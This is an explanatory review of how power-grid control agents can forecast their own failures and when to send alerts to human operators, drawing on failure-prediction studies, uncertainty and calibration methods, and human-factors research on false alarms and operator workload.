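*Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization* (Lehna, Hassouna et al., 2024) was the first large study of models that predict an agent's own failure. It ran three agents on the 118-substation grid from the 2022 competition, taking each through all 1,662 weekly scenarios ten times with different random seeds. The first agent never acted. The second switched connections at a substation when the highest line loading reached 0.95. The third did the same, but also looked for a better layout of the whole grid when the highest loading was between 0.85 and 0.95.

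| | Idle agent | Switching agent | Layout agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 16,620 | 16,620 | 16,620 |
| Failures | 16,474 (99%) | 11,695 (70%) | 11,466 (69%) |

They then sorted the 39,635 failures into five groups, according to how the grid looked one step before failure. Most of the idle agent's failures (56%) fell into a group with many disconnected lines, compared with 12% for each of the active agents. About 60% of the active agents' failures fell into a group where an average of 5.5 substations had changed from their original layout. This doesn't prove that the changes caused the failures, because an agent that switches substations all week will have changed some by the time it fails, whatever the cause.

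One step before failure, the highest line loading averaged 1.43 in the group with disconnected lines but only 1.03 in the group with changed substations. Line loading therefore gave a weaker warning of an active agent's typical failure, even five minutes ahead. This fits Marot and colleagues' 2021 finding that their alarm rules worked better for an idle agent than for an active one.

### Five models and a half-and-half sample

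Lehna and colleagues trained the models on the state of the grid one, three and five steps (5, 15 and 25 minutes) before a failure. As examples of survival, they used heavily loaded moments at least six steps away from any failure. Half of the 189,563 observations were survivals, and the other half was split equally among the three kinds of failure. They used separate scenarios for training and testing so that no model could score well by memorising the weeks it was trained on.

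Three of the five models combine many decision trees, and the other two (CEM and GANDALF) are neural networks. The best, LightGBM, builds each tree to correct the errors of the trees before it.

| | Right class out of four | Survival or failure |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 82% | 87% |
| XGBoost | 80% | 83% |
| CEM | 79% | 84% |
| GANDALF | 79% | 84% |
| Random forest | 73% | 82% |

LightGBM also scored 87% on 6,036 observations from the competition's own validation scenarios, so it had not simply memorised its training weeks.

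The 87% accuracy figure combines false warnings and missed failures, which matter differently to an operator, but the other published scores allow a rough estimate of each. LightGBM's four-class accuracy was 82% on the half-and-half sample and 76% when each class counted equally. If the test sample had the same make-up as the whole, these figures imply that the model recognised about 94% of survivals and put about 70% of failures in exactly the right class. The 87% then implies that it recognised about 80% of failures as failures of some kind. On these estimates, it gave a false warning on about 6% of survivals and missed about 20% of failures. Rounding in the published scores could shift each estimate by a few points.

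This choice of examples is a problem for early alerts, because a moment 35 minutes before a failure can count as a survival. A warning at that time, which is ideal under the 2021 score, would then count as an error. Lehna and colleagues also compare the five models only with each other, not with a simple rule such as predicting failure whenever a line is overloaded. Such a rule might have done nearly as well at five minutes, so it is hard to know how much more the models learned.

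### Why 25 minutes is the hardest

LightGBM assigned high probabilities to the correct class in the easy cases, averaging 90% when the grid survived and 81% when failure was five minutes away. When failure was 25 minutes away, it still assigned survival an average probability of 38%.

The features it relied on help explain this. Of the 30 most important, 16 recorded how long a particular line had been overloaded. Protection disconnects a line after about 15 minutes of overload, so a line has often been overloaded for some time five minutes before a failure, but the overload may not have started 25 minutes before.

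Sudden attacks make early prediction even harder. In 4,057 of the failures, about 10%, the opponent had disconnected a line between substations 21 and 22. Only the generator at substation 18 could then supply the local demand. The lines from there overloaded, and the grid collapsed in less than three steps, whatever the agent did. All three agents had almost the same number of these failures. The grid states 15 and 25 minutes before the collapse therefore predate the attack and contain no sign of it.

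A model can't predict a random attack from the state of the grid, but it can learn that an attack on a particular line would be fatal. An agent on this grid should therefore probably keep a line alert active for that line all the time.

Other important features included the hour of the day and the number of steps since the start of the week. The step count may help in a simulator where every scenario starts at night with a fresh grid, but a real grid never restarts on a schedule. The type of agent ranked 17th, which supports the idea that the same grid state can mean different things for different agents. The highest-ranked generation feature came tenth, and the highest-ranked demand feature came 27th. Lehna and colleagues suggest that fluctuating wind and solar output may affect stability more than demand does.

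These rankings show which inputs improved the model's predictions, not what caused the failures. A long overload might cause a collapse, or both might follow from a mistake the agent made an hour earlier.

### What 87% means when failures are rare

Half of the study's observations came from grids about to fail. In normal operation almost none do, so even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false warnings than correct ones.

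An agent with the 2021 winner's record would fail eight times in about 38,000 steps, or 132 days, and only 40 of those steps would fall in the 25 minutes before a failure. Suppose the model recognises 80% of these 40 steps and gives a false warning on 6% of the others, as estimated above for LightGBM. The study's examples of survival all came from heavily loaded moments, so the fairest assumption is that the agent consults the model only at such moments. The table assumes that these make up one step in ten and include all 40 steps before failures. The last column applies the same error rates to every step.

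| | One step in ten | Every step |
|---|---|---|
| Steps checked | 3,813 | 38,127 |
| Correct warnings | 32 | 32 |
| False warnings | 226 | 2,285 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 12% | 1.4% |
| Warnings per day | 2.0 | 17.5 |

Even the better case produces more than the 1.49 alarms a day that the 2021 attention budget can sustain. If the model were instead wrong on 13% of survivals and 13% of failures, which would also make it 87% accurate overall, it would send four warnings a day, and only 7% of them would be correct.

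False warnings would also cluster, because a grid that looks dangerous at 18:00 will probably still look dangerous at 18:05. Three in a row would use up a full attention budget. A minimum gap between alarms would merge some repeats of both correct and false warnings, so the share of warnings that are correct might hardly change.

For half of the warnings to be correct in the better case, the false-warning rate would have to fall from 6% to below 1%. A developer could lower the rate by requiring a higher probability before the agent sends a warning, but the model would miss more failures. The published results don't include the miss rate at stricter thresholds. ADR Association lists the study's data as a public dataset, so other researchers could calculate that rate.

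### The AINETUS failure forecaster

Newer work tries to look further ahead and to measure how far the prediction can be trusted. Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, lists failure prediction as one of the platform's alarm functions, along with uncertainty modelling and a dashboard for explanations. The forecaster works in six steps:

1. It forecasts load and generation over the next hour.
2. It estimates how uncertain that forecast is.
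3. It estimates how unfamiliar the present situation is to the agent.
4. It simulates the loss of a line.
5. A classifier uses the results to predict whether the agent will fail.
6. Language models write readable rules for the operator.

The hour matches the period a line alert covers and gives the operator much more time than the 25 minutes in Lehna and colleagues' study.

The second step measures aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world itself. For example, no amount of extra training would settle whether a cloud will cover a solar park at 17:00. This uncertainty can matter more than the forecast's central value. Suppose the forecast puts a line at 0.93 of its limit in an hour, with normally distributed errors. The chance of an overload is about one in 4,000 if the standard deviation is 0.02, but about one in 12 if it is 0.05.

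The third step measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the agent's lack of experience and would shrink with more training in similar situations. The forecaster calculates it from a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how sure the agent is about the probabilities it gives to its possible actions. The distribution has one parameter for each action, and the uncertainty u is the number of actions K divided by the sum of the parameters:

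- u = K / (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_K)

A network that produces such parameters is called an evidential network, because each parameter usually equals 1 plus the evidence that training has given for that action. With no evidence at all, every parameter is 1 and u is 1. As the evidence grows, u approaches 0. An invented example with four actions shows what this adds to ordinary probabilities:

| Situation | Evidence for each action | Probability of each action | Epistemic uncertainty |
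|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, with one good action | 16, 0, 0, 0 | 85%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 0.2 |
| Familiar, with four equally good actions | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 25% each | 0.2 |
| Unfamiliar | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 25% each | 1.0 |

In the last two rows, the agent gives every action the same probability. In the second row this is harmless, since any of the four actions would work, but in the third the agent is guessing. An alarm rule based only on the probabilities would treat both cases alike and waste the operator's attention on the harmless one.

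The measure u depends on the number of actions, so 16 units of evidence that give 0.2 with four actions would give 0.93 with 208. A threshold chosen for one agent may therefore be useless for another. The agent can also fail in a familiar situation, because its training may have included many similar situations where nothing worked. And a neural network can produce strong evidence for a state unlike anything in its training, so developers need to check that u rises in such states.

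The simulated line loss and the classifier partly address these gaps. The simulation shows how severe a loss would be, and the classifier can learn from past runs which combinations of severity and uncertainty the agent usually survives. The organisers' 2021 N-1 rule used no such information about the agent.

The rules are meant to make the forecast understandable. Under a hypothetical rule, the agent is likely to fail within the hour if losing a certain line would push another above 1.1 times its limit and the agent's epistemic uncertainty is above 0.6. An operator can check both conditions and may already know a remedy for that overload. But a short rule can't capture everything a classifier does, and a language model can write a convincing rule that is wrong. Developers can test each rule on scenarios the language model has not seen, by counting how often the agent fails when the rule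 applies and how often the rule's prediction differs from the classifier's.

No public figures show how well the forecaster works. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the European Commission's summary of the AI4REALNET project up to September 2025, mentions better failure prediction with graph neural networks but gives no false-alarm or miss rates. The publication list in CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* has no paper on the forecaster. Bessa says the project's code is on GitHub and the last release is planned for March 2027. LF Energy's *AINETUS* calls uncertainty estimation a core part of the platform but lists "smart alarm management" as a future use.

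Graph neural networks are a sensible choice for this problem, and Lehna and colleagues suggested them as future work. LightGBM receives the grid as a long list of numbers, with no direct information about which lines meet at which substation. A graph network passes information between connected points, so its structure changes with the grid when an agent splits a substation. This could help most in predicting the failures of active agents, many of which involve changed layouts.

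### Other responses to uncertainty

Outside grid control, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023), in *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, trained a model to predict an agent's whole future course, so that the agent could tell people what it can and cannot do. They point out that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty compound over time. On a grid, for example, an unexpected rise in demand can push the agent into a layout it has never seen, where its next action is less reliable. A forecaster that estimates the two uncertainties separately and adds them may therefore be too optimistic about the end of the hour.

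Some systems respond to uncertainty without involving a person. *SEVI* (2026), a framework for training robots and similar systems in the real world, has a safety layer that estimates both the risk of breaking a constraint and its own epistemic uncertainty. If either exceeds a threshold, the layer replaces the agent's chosen action with a recovery action. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) uses a fallback controller for local electricity networks when epistemic uncertainty is high. With this fallback, the network stayed within its limits more reliably across a range of conditions.

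A grid-control agent could try a fallback first, since that uses none of the operator's attention, and send an alert only if the danger remained. But the fallback must be reasonably safe, and doing nothing is not safe on an overloaded grid. A slower but more thorough search for remedies, or a return to the original layout, might be better.

Another approach is to tell the operator how robust a warning is. *Probabilistic forecasting of overload alarm significance and robustness in power distribution grids* (Mirshekali, Shadi and Shaker, 2026) forecasts transformer overloads in low-voltage grids. It estimates both kinds of uncertainty, calculates how significant a predicted overload is, and tests whether the alarm would hold if the forecast were wrong. These alarms concern equipment, not an agent's competence, but the robustness test would suit an agent too. An operator might drop other work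 for a warning that would still stand if demand were 5% below the forecast, but not for one that would disappear at 1% below.

### Getting the probabilities right

The rule for when an alert is worth the operator's attention compares the probability of failure with a threshold, so that probability has to be correct, not just higher for dangerous states than for safe ones. A model is calibrated if failures happen as often as it predicts, so that the agent fails in about 20% of the moments when the model gives a 20% chance of failure. Lehna and colleagues report only accuracy and related scores, but a model can have high accuracy and still be badly calibrated.

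A model trained on a half-and-half sample will greatly overestimate the danger in normal operation, even if it is perfectly calibrated on that sample. In the worked example above, with the model consulted on one step in ten, safe steps outnumber those before a failure by 94 to 1, so the agent should divide the model's odds of failure by 94. A prediction of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, then becomes about 9%, and a prediction of 99% becomes about 51%. The uncorrected prediction would have to be above 94% for the corrected probability to exceed the one-in-seven threshold that follows from the default line-alert rewards.

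This correction assumes that only the proportion of failures differs between training and operation. A safer method is to run the agent through complete weeks, record every prediction and adjust the probabilities to match what happened. This takes a lot of data, because checking a prediction of 14% to within about 2 percentage points (one standard error) requires about 300 separate cases. Consecutive steps from one evening count as roughly a single case, because they nearly all end the same way.

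Conformal prediction can limit false alarms without calibrated probabilities. Suppose a developer collects 199 weeks that the agent survived and sorts the model's highest danger score from each week from lowest to highest. If the agent raises an alarm only when the score exceeds the 190th value, the chance of any false alarm in a new week that the agent survives is at most 5%. This limit holds even if the model predicts poorly, because it depends only on how a new week would rank among the old ones.

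The method limits false alarms but not missed failures, and a poor model will miss most of them. The developer has to measure the misses separately, on weeks when the agent failed. The 5% is also an average, so if the 199 weeks come from the whole year, false alarms could be much more common in winter, when the operator is busiest. Separate thresholds for each season would help but would need more weeks.

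The 2021 budget allows ten alarms a week, so an operator could also accept far more than one false alarm in 20 good weeks. A developer might therefore choose a looser limit, such as a false alarm in half of the good weeks, to catch more failures.

### Time, place and a changing agent

An agent with a calibrated probability of failure still doesn't know whether an alert would be useful. LightGBM recognised failures best five minutes ahead, when an alarm is too late to count under the 2021 score. A model built for alerts should learn from states up to an hour before failure and predict when the failure would come, so that the agent can distinguish dangers it should report now from those that can wait. Its developers should measure success by the first warning before each failure, because a model that recognises failures only at the last step can do well when tested on single observations yet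 give the operator almost no time to act.

The model should also predict where the trouble will be. Lehna and colleagues' four classes don't include location, although their analysis shows which lines and regions matter for failures in general. For regional alarms, a developer could label each past failure with the area where the cascade began and train the model to predict that area. For line alerts, the model could take a line as input and estimate the chance of failure if that line were lost now. The opponent on the 118-substation grid can attack 23 lines, so the agent would need 23 estimates at each step. The copied simulations that can test alerts on unattacked lines could also supply the training examples.

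A good forecast doesn't guarantee that a warning will help. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* finds that the main benefit comes from knowing when not to intervene. On a grid, an operator who takes over could interrupt a sequence of actions that was about to work. Other failures can't be prevented at all. A model could perfectly predict the failure of the line between substations 21 and 22 once the attack had happened, but nobody could prevent it with the actions the simulator allows.

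Finally, developers have to check the model again whenever the agent changes. If an update halves the number of failures, the old model's probabilities will be about twice as high as they should be, even if the remaining failures look the same. The failures will probably look different too, since the idle and active agents in Lehna and colleagues' study failed in quite different ways. An update that teaches the agent to clear long overloads would weaken the signs that LightGBM relied on most.

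Better agents also provide fewer failures to learn from. To collect 80 failures from an agent that fails in one week out of 20, a developer needs 1,600 simulated weeks. A simulator can generate these weeks by repeating scenarios with different random seeds, as Lehna and colleagues did. Recording that many weeks in a real control room would take about 30 years, and the agent would have changed many times by then.

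## How human operators respond to alarms

The grid competitions had no human operator. In the 2021 competition, a well-timed alarm earned points whether or not anyone would have answered it, and the attention budget recovered on a fixed schedule. Research on people gives some idea of how realistic these assumptions are. Most of the experiments in this research used students and artificial tasks, so they are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

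### What people do after many false alarms

People who receive many false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, a habit known as probability matching. The rest used an all-or-none strategy.

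Probability matching, in which an operator responds to the same share of alarms as are true, works badly when all the alarms look alike. If a quarter of the alarms are true and the operator answers a quarter at random, the operator misses three quarters of the real problems, and three quarters of the responses go to false alarms.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated chemical-plant control room. In the first, 56 students did mental arithmetic while an alarm system inspected about six containers of product a minute. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true, depending on the group, and the students could not check an alarm before responding. By the second half of the test, the group with 10% true alarms responded to about 16% of its alarms, while the groups with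 70% and 90% true alarms responded to almost all of theirs.

Individual students differed widely from these averages. In the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of alarms, another 16 answered some of them, and three answered nearly all. Ignoring alarms made sense for these students because they lost the same number of points for a missed fault as for a needless response. On a grid, a blackout does far more harm than a needless response, so operators might keep responding for longer.

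Even so, operators would find it hard to be patient with the 2021 winner's alarms. Only about 6% of them were the best relevant alarm before a failure, which is below the lowest share in the experiment. An operator who responded to 16% of alarms at random would have missed about five in six of the useful ones.

Participants behaved very differently when they could check an alarm. In the second experiment, 80 students could look up a heat image of the container, which took about eight seconds and stopped them from doing other work. In the groups where 10% or 30% of alarms were true, nobody ignored nearly all their alarms, and students made the right decision on 98% and 95% of alarms, respectively. But where half or fewer of the alarms were true, students did less of their other work, completing an average of 61 arithmetic tasks compared with 75 in the first experiment. Raising the checking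 time to about 14 seconds in the third experiment had little effect. In the fourth, which added another task, the benefit of checking depended on workload.

This is encouraging for grid control because an operator can check an alert against the flows on the screen. But working out whether an agent is about to fail takes much longer than 14 seconds. The agent could shorten the check by sending its evidence with the alert, such as the line it expects to overload, the remedies it has tried and its estimated chance of failure. In another alarm experiment, people who could see how likely an alarm was to be true responded to fewer alarms but to more of the true ones.

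Stanton et al., in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, found some support for limiting the number of alerts, as the budget does. Participants had to pick out target alarms from a stream in which 2%, 6% or 10% were targets, with a new alarm every one, four or eight seconds. Detection depended on the rate of alarms but not on the share that were targets. Participants could tell targets from other alarms, whereas the alarms in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment all looked the same. Relevance therefore probably matters most when an alert contains little information, as with a regional alarm, which names only an area of the grid.

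### False alarms, missed failures and quiet periods

An operator also has to decide how much to trust the agent when it sends no alarm. In about 3,200 hours of operation, the 2021 winner failed three times without sending a relevant alarm. An operator would have learned that alarms rarely mattered and that silence almost always meant safety, so they might have responded slowly to alarms and stopped monitoring the grid between them.

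People check less when silence is more reliable. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, students checked the "all clear" signals least when 98% of them were right, and significantly more when 93% were. The 2021 winner was right to stay silent in more than 99.9% of its silent hours, so operators would have had very little reason to check. But Jiang and colleagues' robot study found that silence does not necessarily reduce workload.

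Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) compared false alarms and missed faults directly in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge, which left its safe range in 40 of the 80 test trials. For three of the four groups, a computer voice alarm was meant to warn them when this happened. One group had perfect alarms, one had 32 false alarms in addition to the 40 true ones, and one had no alarm for 32 of the 40 faults.

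| | No alarms | Perfect alarms | Many false alarms | Many missed faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond to a true alarm (seconds) | no alarms | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Time to respond to any fault (seconds) | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Ability to tell faults from normal readings (d′, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

False alarms did more harm than missed faults. Students who had many false alarms took four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students with perfect alarms, and they recognised faults less well than students with no alarms. They also tracked the target badly before any alarm sounded. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 in the group with missed faults and between 98 and 131 in the other two groups. The gap between 243 and 182 could be due to chance, but the group with false alarms clearly did worse than the group with perfect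 alarms. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms had made the students watch the gauge even when the system was quiet.

Manzey and colleagues found no such effect in their first experiment, where students kept trusting the "all clear" signals however many false alarms they received. Those students had no other data to look at, whereas Dixon and colleagues' students could see the gauge throughout, which may explain the difference. A grid operator can always see the flows, so Dixon and colleagues' result may be closer to what would happen in a control room.

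A false alarm may continue to use the operator's attention after the operator has dealt with it. Neither experiment can show whether the budget's 16-hour recovery time is too long or too short, because each participant spent less than an hour on the test trials.

### How long it takes to regain the picture

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* explains why taking over from a machine is hard even for an expert. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people to supervise the machine and step in when it fails. The work that remains is often the hardest, and people get less practice at it. Bainbridge also cited vigilance research that found even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

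Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The 2021 competition set a target of 35 minutes' notice. An operator who needed 15 to 30 minutes to understand the grid would then have 5 to 20 minutes left to choose a remedy and carry it out. An alarm 15 minutes before a failure still earned points but might leave no time to act. However, Bainbridge's operators were preparing to run a whole plant for a whole shift. Someone already at the desk, with an alert that identifies a particular line, should need less time.

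Some takeovers are much faster. In a driving-simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), people needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after an automated car returned control to them. This result is probably weak evidence about grids, because a driver can see most of what matters through the windscreen, while a grid operator has to find out which lines are out of service, what the agent has switched and how demand will change over the next hour.

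Operators can also respond poorly when they have been at the controls from the start. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) asked people to keep a simulated chemical reactor from overheating for 18 minutes during a flood of alarms. The participants were mostly students. Their chance of success, estimated with a model fitted to the results, ranged from 22% to 52% depending on the tools they had.

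Researchers could test the 35-minute target by having an agent run a simulated grid for several hours while the operator did other work. The agent would send an alert 15, 35 or 60 minutes before a failure, and the researchers would record how soon the operator could name the threatened line and whether the grid survived. The results could replace the designers' judgement about which alarms come too late or too early.

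### Alarm rates in industry and on real grids

The best-known industry limits on alarms come from EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, EEMUA 191 recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, or 144 a day, and fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Emerson, a supplier of control systems, cites both documents for a maximum long-term average of 12 alarms an hour, or 288 a day. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, defines an alarm flood as a rate too high for the operator to manage, such as more than ten alarms in ten minutes.

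Control rooms can receive thousands of alarms a day. FirstEnergy (2017), an American electricity company, charted the daily alarms in its transmission control room on a scale that went up to 8,000. Two monitored points produced 20% of the alarms. The company concluded that the volume was forcing operators to decide which alarms to ignore. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms caused 85% of the activity and one went off 921 times in a week. It warns that operators facing ten alarms a minute in an emergency will quickly abandon the alarm list.

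The 2021 budget allows 1.5 alarms a day, about a hundredth of the EEMUA average, but the two limits apply to different kinds of work. The British safety regulator HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says that every alarm should have a defined response and give the operator enough time to carry it out. For a familiar alarm, the response may be to change a setting or call a technician. An agent's alert has no defined response, because the agent sends it when it has low confidence that its own responses will work. The operator has to study the grid, look for a remedy and decide whether to take over.

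Comparing alarms by the time they take is fairer than comparing them by number. Suppose a routine alarm takes one minute to handle and an agent's alert takes 35 minutes. Then 144 routine alarms a day take 2.4 hours, and 1.5 alerts a day take about 53 minutes. The agent would increase the number of alarms by only about 1%, but the time spent on them by more than a third.

An individual operator would also have little chance to learn which alerts to trust. The 2021 winner gave a relevant alarm about once every 26 days, so someone working 40 hours a week, or about a quarter of the time, would see one roughly every 110 days. Students in the alarm experiments saw dozens of alarms in under an hour, and Manzey and colleagues also told their students how reliable the alarms were. A grid operator might need similar practice in a simulator.

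Timing also affects the operator's workload. When a major line trips, the control room's other systems raise their own alarms, and an alert sent then has to compete with them for the operator's attention. An alert based on a forecast can arrive before those alarms start, which is another reason to send it early.

Emerson explains that the industrial limits rest largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write them. Like the budget, the limits do not come from measurements of how operators' performance varies with alarm rates.

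### Using operators' behaviour to set the budget

Amazu and colleagues tested whether a control system's ordinary logs could predict operators' mistakes. Eye trackers and caps that record brain activity can provide similar information, but operators may find them too intrusive for daily work. The 92 participants dealt with three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had basic alarms, a second had alarms sorted by priority, a third also had procedures on screen instead of on paper, and a fourth also had an AI assistant that detected faults early and suggested what to do.

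The best model correctly classified 89.5% of test cases as success or error, compared with 72% for always predicting success. It caught about 18 of every 23 errors and wrongly predicted an error in three or four of every 59 successes. The number of alarms was the strongest predictor, followed by which fault the participant faced. Initial reaction time had no predictive value, which suggests that speed alone is a poor measure of an operator's attention.

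This accuracy probably overstates what a live system could achieve. The logs covered each entire test, and a mistake can trigger more alarms, so the model partly predicted errors from their consequences. Each participant also dealt with three faults, so the random splits could put the same person in both the training and the test data. When Amazu and colleagues added the participants' own ratings of their workload and understanding to a second model, the final version included those ratings but not the number of alarms. A high alarm count may therefore matter mainly as a sign that someone is overloaded or has lost track of the situation.

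The study also compared the support tools. The table shows the best model's estimates of the chance of success for the two harder faults.

| | Basic alarms | Sorted alarms | On-screen procedures added | AI assistant added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate fault | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| Fault with an alarm flood | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |

Participants who had the assistant recovered from the two easier faults faster than those who had only on-screen procedures. In the alarm flood, the assistant made no significant difference to errors. A grid-control agent's advice might likewise be least useful in the emergencies where operators particularly need it.

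The European AI4REALNET project plans to collect data from operators of critical networks. CORDIS lists 62 indicators and 12 scenarios for power grids, railways and air traffic control, with protocols for measuring workload, trust and user experience. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* divides the work into two validation campaigns. The CORDIS summary, which covers the project up to September 2025, describes methods but gives no results with operators. To evaluate alerts, the campaigns would need to measure at least how many alerts operators answer, how long they take to decide, and whether the grid performs better after they intervene than it would have with the agent alone.

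Designers could use such data to set the numbers in the attention budget. If operators needed 20 minutes to study an unfamiliar overload and five for a familiar one, an alert about the unfamiliar overload could use 1 unit of the budget and an alert about the familiar one 0.25, instead of 1 each. Trials with different gaps between alerts would show how soon an operator can handle another one well, which could be used to set the recovery rate.

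A more ambitious approach would drop the budget and count the harm that each false alert does to later responses. Suppose one false alert lowers the chance that an operator answers each useful warning over the next year by one percentage point. If the operator could prevent five blackouts that year, each causing 100 units of harm, the false alert does 0.01 × 5 × 100, or 5 units of harm, plus the time wasted on it. The agent could use this total as the harm of a false alert when deciding whether to send an alert. An agent that often needs rescuing would then have to be more careful about false alerts than one that rarely does, because it depends more on the operator's trust.

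Logs avoid the discomfort of wearable sensors, but operators who know they are being monitored might acknowledge alerts quickly just to look attentive. Logs also miss phone calls and conversations in the control room. Workload is hard to infer even with richer data. Amazu and colleagues cite an earlier study that classified workload from speech, alarms and system activity with an accuracy of 61% for crews and about 72% for single operators.

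Operators also differ, as the split among Manzey and colleagues' students shows. A budget set for the average operator could suit very few of them, while a personal one would require a record of each operator's behaviour. These differences make small trials less informative than they look. If twenty operators each receive four alerts, the trial yields 80 responses. If half of those responses are correct, the standard error is about 6 percentage points when all 80 are independent, but 11 when each operator responds to all four alerts in the same way.

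### Assistants in grid control rooms in 2026

GridOptions, the best-documented AI tool in a transmission control room, advises operators and leaves the decisions to them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first AI-based decision-support tool in such a room. TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, uses it to find ways to relieve overloaded lines. The tool shows evidence for and against several options, so operators compare them instead of accepting or rejecting just one. This is meant to keep operators from trusting the tool too much or too little.

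In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a design thesis written with TenneT, Koster (2025) found that the GridOptions tool still works in one direction, giving context and recommendations to the operator. Koster also describes how operators gather information from many separate systems and have less time to find good remedies when forecasts turn out wrong. An agent with its own screen and alarm sound would add to that load. TenneT and other grid companies are working towards "hypervision", a single interface that would combine these tools and highlight the most important information.

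Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues evaluated operators' experience with GridOptions in a 2025 paper that CORDIS lists among AI4REALNET's publications. Such an evaluation can show whether operators find the options clear and useful, but not how they would cope with a sudden handover, because operators using GridOptions make the decisions throughout.

AINETUS is the AI4REALNET toolset that includes the failure forecaster. In one use case, described in Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, the assistant is meant to move from simulation to real operation and alert the operator when limited data prevent full autonomy. The competitions had no such alert because their agents had nearly complete information about the grid. A real agent might lose a measurement or receive a wrong one, and would need to warn the operator even if every line appeared safe.

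AINETUS is open source, so grid companies can now download and adapt it, but that does not mean any of them runs it in a control room. The competition's designers created the attention budget for an agent that carries out its own actions, and none of these sources describes such an agent operating on a real transmission grid.
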